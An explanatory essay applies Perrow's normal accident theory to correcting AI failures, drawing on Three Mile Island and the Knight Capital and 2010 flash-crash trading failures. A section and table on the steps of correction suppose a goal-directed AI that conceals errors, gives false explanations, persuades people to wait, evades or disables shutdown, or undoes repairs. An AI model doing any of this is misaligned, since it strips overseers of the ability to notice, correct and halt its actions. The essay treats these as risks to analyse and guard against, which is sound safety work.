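# Tight coupling and interactive complexity as limits on correcting AI failures

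## What are tight coupling and interactive complexity?

Normal accident theory tries to explain why some technologies fail badly even when competent people design and run them. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant and set it out in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). In his account, two properties make a system prone to such failures. Interactive complexity means that a system's parts can affect one another in unplanned sequences that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that the system has little slack, so a change in one part quickly forces changes in others, and nobody can pause the process while they work out what is wrong. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small faults will sooner or later combine in a way that defeats the safeguards. He called the result a normal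 accident, or system accident. His cases are reactors, chemical plants, ships, aircraft and dams, and none involves AI.

Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's own characteristics, even if they happen rarely. In the 1999 edition of his book, excerpted at length by an anonymous reader in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), he compared them to dying, which is normal for everyone although each person does it only once.

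### Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island had two water circuits. Water in the primary circuit, under high pressure, carried heat from the core to the steam generators, where it turned water in the secondary circuit into steam that drove the turbine. Dick Piccard's *Book Review* (2011), a summary of Perrow's book for a course at Ohio University, describes the events of 28 March 1979. Pumps in the secondary circuit stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from a seal in the purifying equipment and caused a false signal. Emergency pumps started as they should have, but valves that maintenance staff had closed two days earlier and never reopened blocked the flow. A repair tag hung over one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators.

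The reactor shut down automatically, but the danger remained because nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat for days after the chain reaction stops, and no water was reaching the steam generators to carry that heat away. Steam generators of this make could boil dry in two or three minutes. *Normal accident at three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981) gives 15 and 30 minutes for two rival designs.

Pressure rose in the primary circuit, and a relief valve opened to reduce it but then stuck open. Engineers had added an indicator for this valve after an earlier failure, but it showed only whether the controls had sent a signal to close the valve. The indicator correctly showed that the signal had been sent, which led the operators to believe that the valve was shut. Over 140 minutes, the reactor lost 32,000 gallons of cooling water through the valve, about a third of its supply. According to Piccard, the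 stopped pumps, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading indicator all came into play within the first thirteen seconds.

The operators then made things worse by doing what their training had taught them. High-pressure pumps had begun to flood the core with cold water, but the pressurizer, a surge tank whose cushion of steam absorbs shocks in the pipework, appeared to be filling up. A pressurizer full of water can't absorb shocks, and pipes may break, so the operators followed standard procedure and cut the injection back. In the core, water was turning to steam. The plant had no instrument that directly measured the water level in the core, and the available readings suggested that the core was safely under water. So many alarms were sounding that the operators had to turn some off, and the computer that printed the plant's data fell an hour and a half behind at one point.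 One supervisor later testified that "each time we made a decision it was based on something we knew about."

About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived saw what the crew had missed. More than half of the core melted. Perrow judges in his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001) that without this newcomer the whole core could have melted and broken through the containment, releasing large amounts of radiation. He adds that three of the four failures had happened before, and that staff would easily have coped with any one of them alone.

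The President's Commission that investigated the accident blamed nearly everyone, and the operators most. Consultants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead blamed the equipment design, the way the control room presented information, the emergency procedures and the training. Perrow went further than either: "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in the essay *High reliability organizations*, 2019). His best evidence is what happened to the injection rule. In September 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cut back injection in much the same situation, and escaped damage to the core because the plant was running at about nine percent of capacity. Engineers at Babcock and Wilcox, which had built the Three Mile Island reactor, wanted to warn other plants, but colleagues feared that telling operators not to cut back would fill pressurizers with water. The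 company sent out the warning only after Three Mile Island. Several months later the new instruction proved dangerous at another plant, and the company moved most of the way back to the old one. It is hard to call the crew's choice a simple blunder when experts with months to think could not settle on a rule, and when operators have to decide about injection before they can know what kind of leak they have.

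### Interactive complexity

Perrow calls an interaction linear when it belongs to the expected sequence of production, or when it is unplanned but easy to see. If a crane drops its load on a boiler, the crane operator understands at once what has happened, even though nobody planned it. Complex interactions are those that designers did not intend, or intended and then forgot, and that people on the spot cannot see or understand.

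His encyclopedia entry lists the traits that produce them. Parts that are unrelated in production stand close together. Subsystems share a component, called a common-mode connection, so when that component fails, everything that depends on it fails too, and operators face two or more sets of symptoms mixed together. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another saves fuel but creates this kind of link. Feedback loops carry the effects of a change back to where it started. Controls influence one another. Staff have few substitutes for a missing material or specialist. Information is indirect, as at Three Mile Island, where operators had to infer the water level from other readings. Finally, nobody fully understands some of the processes, which is common in plants that transform materials chemically or by fission instead of assembling them.

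Perrow's example of the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* shows how proximity can link parts of a system that no designer had connected, in this case the cargo and the engine room. Coming up the Mississippi near New Orleans, the tanker scraped a sunken wreck, and the gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and flowed faster. It leaked past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew fought the fire with water, which spread the oil.

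A system can be advanced without being complex in Perrow's sense. In his 1999 edition, he classes the production of fighter aircraft as linear, though it is difficult, and universities as complex, though they contain little machinery. The distinction is a matter of degree, since the great majority of interactions in every system are linear. Piccard suggests that perhaps 90 percent are linear in a vulnerable system and 99 percent in a safer one, so a modest number of hidden links is enough to make a system vulnerable.

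Safety devices can add to that number. Perrow cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who concluded that redundant components were the nuclear industry's main defence against common-mode failure and also a main source of it. At the Fermi breeder reactor near Detroit, for example, a safety committee insisted on adding pieces of zirconium sheet, which never appeared on the blueprints. One piece tore loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted.

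### Tight coupling

Engineers used the word "coupling" before sociologists did. The essay *when accidents are normal* quotes Perrow's gloss, "no slack or buffer or give between two items". His list of traits compares tightly and loosely coupled systems point by point:

| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The process cannot wait | Staff can let it wait |
| Order of steps | Fixed | Staff can rearrange it |
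| Methods | One way to reach the goal | Several ways |
| Supplies, equipment, people | Little to spare | Some to spare |
| Buffers and backups | Only those that designers planned | Others turn up by luck |
| Substitutes | Few, and planned beforehand | Staff can improvise them |

The rows on buffers and substitutes matter most for recovery. People can often improvise with whatever is at hand in a loosely coupled system, but in a tightly coupled one the designers must have planned the remedy in advance, and the accidents at issue are the ones they did not foresee. Improvisation is still sometimes possible. At Three Mile Island, staff kept coolant moving with two pumps not designed to cool a damaged core. One failed quickly, but the other ran for days, until natural circulation could take over.

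Loose coupling also has a drawback, which Perrow observed in his 1981 article: in the organisations around the reactor, it "muffles warnings". The Davis-Besse memo passed from office to office at Babcock and Wilcox and stalled, because each department had other priorities and nothing forced any of them to act. Perrow doubted that linking the whole industry together would have helped, because every plant would then be overwhelmed by alerts from all the others.

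### Dams and universities

Perrow charted systems on two axes, one running from linear to complex interactions and the other from loose to tight coupling. A dam is linear and tightly coupled. When part of it fails, engineers can understand what has happened, but they cannot isolate the broken part and may not be able to repair it in time. A university is complex and loosely coupled. Its departments, courses and committees affect one another in ways nobody planned, some of them welcome. But if a teacher is absent, another can stand in, and the administration can delay or withdraw a bad decision.

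Nuclear plants are in the corner of the chart that combines complex interactions with tight coupling, and the post office is near the opposite corner. Power grids, which are also on the chart, belong on the tight side by Perrow's criteria because operators cannot set aside surplus electricity the way a post office can set aside letters. In 1981 he classed electrical power distribution as "fairly benign" compared with reactors and toxic chemicals, though still able to do considerable harm.

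Dams and universities show why Perrow needed two dimensions. Coupling concerns how much time people have to respond, and complexity concerns how well they can understand what is happening. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary on a US government patient-safety site, describes tightly coupled processes as ones that must finish within a certain period once begun. It classes many health care organisations as complex but only hospitals as tightly coupled. People at a failing dam may understand their situation perfectly and still have no time to change it, while people at a university may be thoroughly confused but have a whole term to sort it out. Even a few hours can matter a great deal at a dam. Perrow contrasts the disaster at Italy's Vaiont dam, where the people below had no warning and died in great numbers, with the failure of the Teton dam in the United States, where a few hours'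 notice kept the deaths to a handful.

When both are missing, harm can occur before anyone diagnoses the problem. At Three Mile Island, the steam generators could run dry in two or three minutes. The crew took eight minutes to find the closed valves, and the relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes.

### System accidents and component failure accidents

Perrow uses the term system accident only when several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow an expected sequence. Both begin with a broken part or a mistake. The distinction depends on whether designers and trained operators could have foreseen how one failure would lead to the next, not on the size of the damage or the nature of the first fault.

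Component failure accidents are far more common than system accidents. Piccard reports Perrow's estimates for the American nuclear industry, where about 10 percent of roughly 3,000 event reports a year described accidents rather than minor incidents, and perhaps 5 to 10 percent of those were system accidents. That is 15 to 30 system accidents a year, very few of which hurt anybody.

Perrow concluded that several famous disasters were not truly system accidents, including the *Challenger* space shuttle, Chernobyl, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and the gas release at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people by his figures. In each, designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes that they could have avoided. Bhopal also led him to separate accidents from catastrophes. The US government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over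 20 years that could have been as deadly as Bhopal, but none killed as many people, because the wind blew another way or few people lived nearby. A system accident may therefore do little harm, and mysterious interactions may not be needed for a catastrophe.

Three Mile Island is a slightly awkward founding case by this standard. Perrow writes that in the purest system accident no one did anything seriously wrong, but also that the company's people did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He replies that trying harder would only have postponed the accident. Critics have resisted this counterfactual claim. The rival school of high-reliability theory puts more trust in training and learning from experience, and the paper *Beyond Normal Accidents* calls Perrow's theory "unnecessarily pessimistic".

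### Who should decide in an emergency

Perrow argued that tight coupling and interactive complexity require conflicting kinds of authority. A tightly coupled process is fast and its steps are fixed, so the response to a failure has to be immediate and coordinated. Only those at the top of the organisation can see the whole system, which favours centralised decisions and procedures that staff drill and then follow. But when small failures interact unexpectedly, only the people closest to the equipment are likely to understand what is happening, and they need the freedom to depart from the procedure. An organisation that runs a complex and tightly coupled system needs both arrangements at once, which Perrow thought difficult and perhaps impossible. The injection rule at Three Mile Island is a small example. The operators followed a central instruction that was wrong for that leak, but a crew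 that felt free to ignore instructions might have done serious damage on another day.

In practice, he found that designers and managers of risky systems tended to favour centralisation and neglect the advantages of leaving decisions to operators. He also conceded that an immediate central response to a failure had benefits. He saw no clear solution short of massive redesign, which would make the systems less efficient.

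### What Perrow wanted done

These systems exist because they are efficient. Tight coupling makes operation as economical as possible and maximizes throughput, and shared components save fuel and space. Perrow contrasts Canada's reactors, reportedly more forgiving and less efficient, with American ones, which engineers scaled up from a smaller, safer navy design to cut costs. Still, he thought a system's place on the chart could change. Most systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have since become more linear or more loosely coupled. Air traffic control did so when new technology allowed separation rules and narrow routes, which keep a disturbance to one aircraft from spreading to the rest.

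For systems that have not made that change and could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas, he argued that society should abandon some, cut others back sharply, and completely redesign others to make their interactions more linear and their coupling looser. In the 1984 book, he weighs each technology's catastrophic potential against what society would lose without it. He puts nuclear power and nuclear weapons in the group to abandon, some marine transport and DNA research in the group to restrict, and chemical plants, air traffic control and mining among the systems to tolerate and improve. He did not reject technologies solely for being complex and tightly coupled, since chemical plants are both.

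By 2001 he had added global financial markets and software failures to his list of possible new cases, but he had also narrowed the theory's scope. Many computers failed when the year 2000 arrived, but the failures stayed isolated, which he took as evidence that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had supposed. He now thought the theory best fit single, hard-wired systems, such as one reactor or one part of the world's financial transactions, and that these systems might be only loosely coupled to each other. For them he recommended smaller, more practical measures alongside the drastic ones, such as making operators pay the full cost of accidents, moving plants away from cities, and separating things that don't need to be together, like the pools of spent fuel that sit on top of some nuclear reactors.

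## Why might an AI failure go uncorrected when nothing resists correction?

The crew at Three Mile Island could not correct the reactor's failure in time, even though the reactor had no aims. Many fears about losing control of AI instead concern a system with a persistent goal, meaning an aim it keeps pursuing across situations, including when people try to stop or change it. Such a system might conceal its errors, evade shutdown or undo repairs. It seems natural to expect that people will notice and fix the failures of AI systems without such goals.

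### The reassuring argument

A faulty AI system without a persistent goal doesn't resist repair, much as a faulty boiler doesn't. If an ordering system buys too much stock, anyone can see the surplus in the warehouse. The system does nothing to keep its access when a manager cuts it off, and a correct repair lasts. Engineers also learn from each failure, so the system should become safer with use.

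The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a broader version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They argue that a system has to perform reliably in less critical settings before an organisation lets it make consequential decisions. In their example, a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal if it took the instruction literally, and the result would be "immediate shutdown and redesign".

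Narayanan and Kapoor favour audits, monitoring, limited access rights, reversible actions, and circuit breakers, which halt activity automatically when it crosses a preset threshold. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because they expect that person to start approving decisions without checking them, or the firm to lose out to a less careful rival. For tasks that need superhuman speed, such as reactor control, engineers already build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and leave people in charge of the whole. Institutions also learn from failures. New curbs on trading followed the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in US share prices to which automated trading may have contributed. Carelessness can also hurt a business. Cruise, a self-driving car company with a weaker safety record than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind.

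Monitoring and auditing are easier when nothing resists correction, because they then have to catch only unintended errors. But an error can escape testing without any deception, as one of the essay's cases shows. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the test data partly contained the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably use the case to explain why safety-critical fields adopt complex models slowly, and people did eventually find the error.

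Early tests remove the failures that somebody thought to test for. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from industrial disasters, argues in Perrow's terms that if designers had foreseen a failure, they would probably have redesigned the system to prevent it. The failures that remain will mostly be unexpected. Whether people can correct these failures depends on how quickly they can understand them and how much time they have.

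Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some arrangements would weaken control. An AI agent that ran almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss if it misbehaved. They also expect firms to be tempted to let AI carry out larger tasks from end to end, which makes its work harder to follow, but they expect the resulting risks to discourage firms from going too far. They exclude military AI from their analysis.

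### The steps of correction

To correct a failure, people have to notice it, diagnose it, decide what to do, act, and restore the service. Each step can fail even when nothing resists it, and a goal-directed system could make each one harder.

| Step | What can block it without an opponent | What a goal-directed system could do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The output looks normal, or monitoring runs late | Conceal the error |
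| Diagnose | Several parts interact, and readings mislead | Give a false explanation |
| Decide | Procedures are slow, or nobody clearly has authority | Persuade people to wait |
| Act | The command arrives after the damage | Evade or disable the stop |
| Restore | Nobody can still do the work by hand | Undo the repair |

A person supervising an automated system can still miss its mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft after identification systems failed and the operators, who nominally controlled the weapon, approved its mistaken requests. In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas discusses the case as an example of automation bias, the habit of trusting an automated system without question. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, traces such failures to earlier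 choices by procurement officials and contractors that set users up to fail. The Patriot ran conventional software, but the same habit could affect anyone who supervises a learned system that is usually right.

Interactive complexity mainly hinders diagnosis. Maas points out that when an AI system goes wrong, the cause may be a sensor, biased training data, a hostile input or a virus, and the failure itself may not reveal which. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes an experiment in which a simulated household robot explained its own failures with about 90 percent accuracy, and the explanations made inexperienced users better at correcting them. But Williams and Yampolskiy also argue that a system that reports only that it has malfunctioned is easier to fix than one that gives misleading details. They compare such details to the conflicting pressure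 gauges that confused the crew at Three Mile Island.

A correct diagnosis doesn't help if nobody acts on it, as the stalled warning at Babcock and Wilcox showed. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for similar gaps at companies that develop advanced AI, using public documents to model a generic company whose staff write code with an AI agent. Those documents identify someone who can widen a system's deployment but nobody who can narrow it, and they mention a power to pause without naming who holds it. The companies may well have filled these gaps internally.

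Restoring a service depends on manual fallback, which is the staff, skills, tools and records that let people do a task when the automated system is down. Without it, a firm may find the fault and switch off the system but still be unable to resume the service.

Tight coupling doesn't block any one step. It shortens the time available for all of them.

Unlike these obstacles, a goal-directed opponent can attack every step and change tactics when people respond. Tight coupling and lost skills don't adapt, so an organisation that adds a week's stock or retrains its staff can expect to keep most of the benefit. Carlucci and colleagues draw the same distinction. One of their methods assumes that problems arise from people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions, and that assumption would fail for an agent that adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring.

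### When correction is fast enough

Correction is timely if

detection time + decision time + action time < propagation time

where propagation time runs from the first fault until serious or irreversible harm. The clock starts at the fault, so every hour in which nobody notices comes out of the time left for everything else. At Three Mile Island, the steam generators could boil dry before the crew had even found the closed valves.

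Safety engineers already use this condition. They call its right-hand side the process safety time, which is the time between a failure and the hazardous event if the safety function does not operate. The industry association EEMUA takes this term from the standard IEC 61508-2 in *Process Safety Time*. A common rule of thumb is that the safety function should respond in less than half the process safety time. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, regards the choice of one half as a judgement about how cautious to be.

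The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, applies the same test to vehicle electronics. As *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains, a system must detect a fault and react to it in less time than the fault would take to cause a hazardous event. Engineers can shorten the response by moving a car's computing into one central unit, because signals then pass through fewer components. But if that unit fails, everything that relies on it fails too, unless the designers add a backup. Speeding up the response can therefore make the system's parts less independent.

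The condition is harder to apply to the accidents that interested Perrow. To estimate propagation time, engineers need some idea of the path from fault to harm. Nobody has anticipated that path in a system accident, so the engineers' estimate may be badly wrong.

Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control, in their setting, as the point when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes soon enough to prevent serious harm. One unsafe event they identify is a shutdown command that reaches an AI agent after it has already produced something dangerous. This can happen without the agent resisting, since the warning signal may have waited in a queue or the company's procedure for approving the shutdown may have taken too long. They also question whether a 30-minute delay in monitoring is short enough, given how fast an agent can act.

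### Stopping and repairing

People can correct a failure without diagnosing it only when the system has a safe state, in which they can stop or hold it without the stop itself doing serious harm. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) gives the example of a car that stops in a safe location. Whoever stops the car needs to know that something is wrong but not what. Engineers call systems with a safe state fail-safe.

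Systems without a safe state have to keep working through a fault. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) is about cars that cannot be made safe immediately by switching off the automation. These cars need a second system that can take over the driving before the fault becomes critical. Without a backup, people have to repair the system while it runs, and correction then includes the time needed to diagnose the fault. Similarly, the automatic shutdown at Three Mile Island did not fully stop the reactor, which kept producing heat after the chain reaction ended.

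Rolling a system back to an earlier working version doesn't require a full diagnosis, but people still have to know which component to roll back, and in a complex system that may be the difficult part. Stopping a system can also create a new deadline. A hospital can manage without its ordering system for a while, but the shutdown may stay safe only as long as the hospital's stock or manual fallback lasts.

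### An invented example

Suppose a wholesaler supplies insulin to 40 hospitals and an AI system decides the quantities. After an update, the system sends too little. The hospitals hold 48 hours of stock, so patients would start to go without insulin 48 hours after the fault. The figures are invented.

Staff notice the problem after nine hours, when a pharmacist queries a delivery. Managers take two hours to decide. Staff then need three hours to switch off the system and send out last week's quantities by van. The total of 14 hours is well inside the limit and also satisfies the engineers' rule of thumb.

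Now suppose the hospitals save money by cutting their stock to 12 hours. The fault is the same and everyone works as quickly as before, but patients go without for two hours before the vans arrive. The table adds three variations.

| Case | Notice | Diagnose | Decide | Act | Total hours | In time with 48 hours of stock? | In time with 12 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff send last week's quantities | 9 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 14 | Yes | No |
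| Last week's quantities no longer fit, so engineers must find the fault | 9 | 30 | 2 | 3 | 44 | Yes, barely | No |
| The clerks who could send orders by hand have left | 9 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 31 | Yes | No |
| An automatic alarm detects short deliveries | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 9 | Yes | Yes |

With 48 hours of stock, the reassuring argument holds in every row, even when the staff have lost their skills or the fault is obscure. With 12 hours, it holds only if the wholesaler installed the right alarm beforehand, as Perrow would expect of a tightly coupled system.

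### Perrow's theory applied to AI

Maas argued in 2018 that AI may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Many AI systems are opaque, so people may not recognise near misses and learn from them. AI systems that trade shares or operate in cyberspace also act so fast that errors are "hard to halt in time", even with a person supervising. Like Perrow, he doubted that extra safety devices would solve this, since monitoring software and automatic fail-safes can fail without anyone noticing. Competition makes matters worse by rewarding speed.

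He allowed for exceptions, such as a court that uses an algorithm to help with sentencing, where the people who act on its output work slowly and so have some chance to spot errors. Companies in health care or transport may also exchange lessons, because they share an interest in safety. He argued from the features of AI systems and from analogies, many of them with conventional technology such as the Patriot and nuclear warning systems. He did not count AI accidents, and he called his ideas for preventing them largely speculative.

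Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, who research language technology, took up the argument in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023). Older translation software worked in separate stages, and checks at each stage could catch an error before it spread. A modern neural network does the whole job at once, without such checks. The paper adds two properties to complexity and coupling. Availability means that almost anyone can obtain and run an AI model, so failures can start anywhere. Incompleteness means that models work only up to a certain level of accuracy and often fail in new settings.

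Their account of incompleteness drew partly on Chan's 2021 workshop paper *Loss of Control: "Normal Accidents" and AI Systems*, which also applied Perrow's theory to AI. They credit Chan with the point that models may perform poorly on data unlike their training data, with unwanted consequences in real use. Such failures are hard to notice early because developers usually test a model on data that resembles its training data.

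Bianchi and colleagues first describe AI as "increasingly coupled" and as meeting Perrow's criteria exactly. Later they admit that "AI models are not tightly coupled", because few systems at the time fed one model's output into another. They expected this to change, and thought the AI of the day was unlikely to cause severe destruction. Their examples are not clearly system accidents. When Facebook's software mistranslated "good morning" as "attack them" and the police arrested a man, one component failed and the rest followed in a fairly simple sequence. They also cite Chernobyl as confirming Perrow's account, although Perrow himself did not class it as a system accident.

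They use the word coupling for links between components, whereas Perrow also meant a lack of slack. In his sense, several linked models that produce a report for a meeting next week are loosely coupled, while a single model that controls a fast process may be tightly coupled. Their proposed remedy fits his meaning better. For a car that takes spoken commands through a language model, they suggest a screen that asks the user to confirm each operation, which adds a pause and a human check before the car acts. The screen would do little to protect users who confirm everything by habit.

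The claim that few systems link models together quickly became outdated. The blog post *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control* dates the change to OpenAI's support for plug-ins, which connect its models to other software. By 2026, Carlucci and colleagues could describe much more closely linked systems in software development, though not in finance, power grids or logistics. In their model, an AI agent writes code, another AI tool helps to review it, and automated monitors score the agent's behaviour for risk. The agent later reads its own earlier code as context for new tasks, so its mistakes can get into the tests that should catch them. One set of company policies governs the agent, the reviewers and the monitors, so if managers gradually relax those policies, all the safeguards weaken together.

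Some slack remains, because a person usually has to approve code before it enters the company's codebase. But Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that runs after the agent's session ends, so the reviewer may approve the code before the monitor's risk score arrives.

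## How much time did people have when automated markets failed?

Financial markets are a good place to measure how long people have to correct an automated system, because exchanges record the time of every trade and regulators investigate the worst failures. In four real market failures between 2010 and 2016, the damage took between 38 seconds and 45 minutes, compared with the 12 or 48 hours the hospitals had in the invented insulin example. Investigators traced two of the four to particular programs, both of which followed fixed rules that people had written. Any lesson for AI therefore has to come from the speed of trading and the lack of working limits, since a learned system could have both.

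### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US stockbroking firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it sent the market millions of orders that no customer had placed and lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

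The fault was in SMARS, a program that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. Other parts of Knight's system passed SMARS a "parent" order, such as a customer's request to buy shares, and SMARS sent out one or more "child" orders to fill it. A SMARS function called Power Peg used a counter to track how many shares it had traded, so that it would stop once it had filled the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the parent order was filled. This did no harm for seven years because no order activated the function.

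In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new programme for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight meant to delete the old code so that "yes" would activate the new function instead. From 27 July it installed the new code on SMARS's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed. The flag now activated the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

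The first symptom appeared at about 8:01 a.m. Eastern time, as SMARS processed customers' orders for early trading. An internal system began to send emails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled", referring to a function that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier. A group of Knight staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they came in.

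When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for every parent order it received, no matter how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but didn't pass this information to SMARS. In 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares.

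Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In 74 others it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. Its trading also distorted prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of all trading.

### The attempted repair

At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in the 33 Account, an internal account that held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. But because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where these ones came from. The monitoring tool they relied on fell behind and gave inaccurate reports when trading was heavy. It also raised no alarms and didn't display the accounts' limits, so whoever was watching had to know the limits already.

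Knight had no procedure for such an incident. It relied mainly on its technology team, which looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. In one attempted repair, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, and Power Peg was still on those servers, so they began to fail in the same way as the eighth.

This was in effect a rollback, presumably a natural choice because new code is the obvious suspect when a fault appears on its first day in use. But a rollback only helps if the earlier version still works under current conditions. The old software had been safe only as long as no order carried the flag, and Knight restored it while flagged orders were arriving. Staff already had the emails that named Power Peg, but nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the opening either.

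Knight could have stopped SMARS without diagnosing the fault, by disconnecting it from the market. Some customers' orders would have gone unfilled and the firm would have been left with the positions it had already built up, but the harm would have stopped growing, which is close to a safe state. The SEC concluded that technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight did have automatic shutdowns elsewhere, but only for certain strategies in one trading group.

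Knight had also had an earlier warning. In October 2011 it ran a disaster recovery test over a weekend, and on Monday morning one of its desks was still using the test data to generate prices for real trades. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight responded by restricting that system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a line to a checklist. It didn't consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. This weakens the hope that automated systems become safer as firms learn from each failure, because Knight learned mainly how to avoid repeating the same mistake.

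Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the missing precautions were cheap and well known. The SEC judged that a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have prevented the episode. Federal rules already required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, and Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate meant to confirm that the firm complied. The certificate was defective, and the reviews behind it had never covered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned.

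### Counting the seconds

Knight's two unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion. If they grew evenly over the 45 minutes, they grew by about $2.5 million a second. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the 33 Account but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. At the average rate, the account would have passed its limit in about one second. The real rate must have varied, but even at a tenth of the average, this would have taken about eight seconds.

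If the loss also grew evenly, it grew by about $10 million a minute. On that assumption, the table shows what Knight would have lost if it had stopped SMARS sooner.

| SMARS stops after | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $0.2 million |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| 15 minutes | $2.2 billion | $153 million |
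| 45 minutes (actual) | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

These figures are rough because the actual loss depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares. Smaller positions are usually easier to sell, so an early stop might have saved even more. Knight's staff had enough time to stop the system, though not to find the fault while it was still trading. Only an automatic limit could have acted within the first second, but a person who saw the 33 Account growing and had the authority to disconnect SMARS could plausibly have done so within five minutes and saved about nine-tenths of the money.

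How much time Knight had also depends on the starting point. It had seven years from the change to the counter in 2005, at most five days from the missed server, and 89 minutes from the first email, almost twice as long as the faulty trading lasted. Once the market opened, it had seconds before the account passed its limit and a few minutes before the loss became very large. Almost all of the available time came before anyone could see unusual trades, when the only clues were an unchecked server and some unread emails.

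### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Knight's failure began inside one firm, but on 6 May 2010 programs belonging to many firms reacted to one another, and the program that set off the fall followed its instructions. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, published their account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes its timeline at length and adds an analysis of trading in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

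Prices were already unusually volatile that day, and buyers were becoming scarcer. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already held against a fall. It used a program that aimed to account for 9 percent of the contracts traded over the previous minute, whatever the price. The program's own sales could make it sell faster. If other traders passed the contracts rapidly among themselves, the volume rose and the program sped up, even though the extra trading didn't mean that more people wanted to own the contracts.

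Some traders make a living by buying from sellers in a hurry and reselling shortly afterwards. They cushion a market against sudden selling, but they rarely hold much for long. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net holdings of these traders in the E-mini never exceeded 6,000 contracts on that day or the three days before. Between 2:32 and 2:45 the fund company's program sold about 35,000 contracts, or roughly 2,700 a minute, so the traders' largest combined holding equalled little more than two minutes of the program's selling.

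Longer-term buyers bought some of the rest, as did arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures while selling the matching shares, or funds that track the index, which spread the fall from the futures market to the stock market.

By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the E-mini, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. The exchange then paused trading automatically for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

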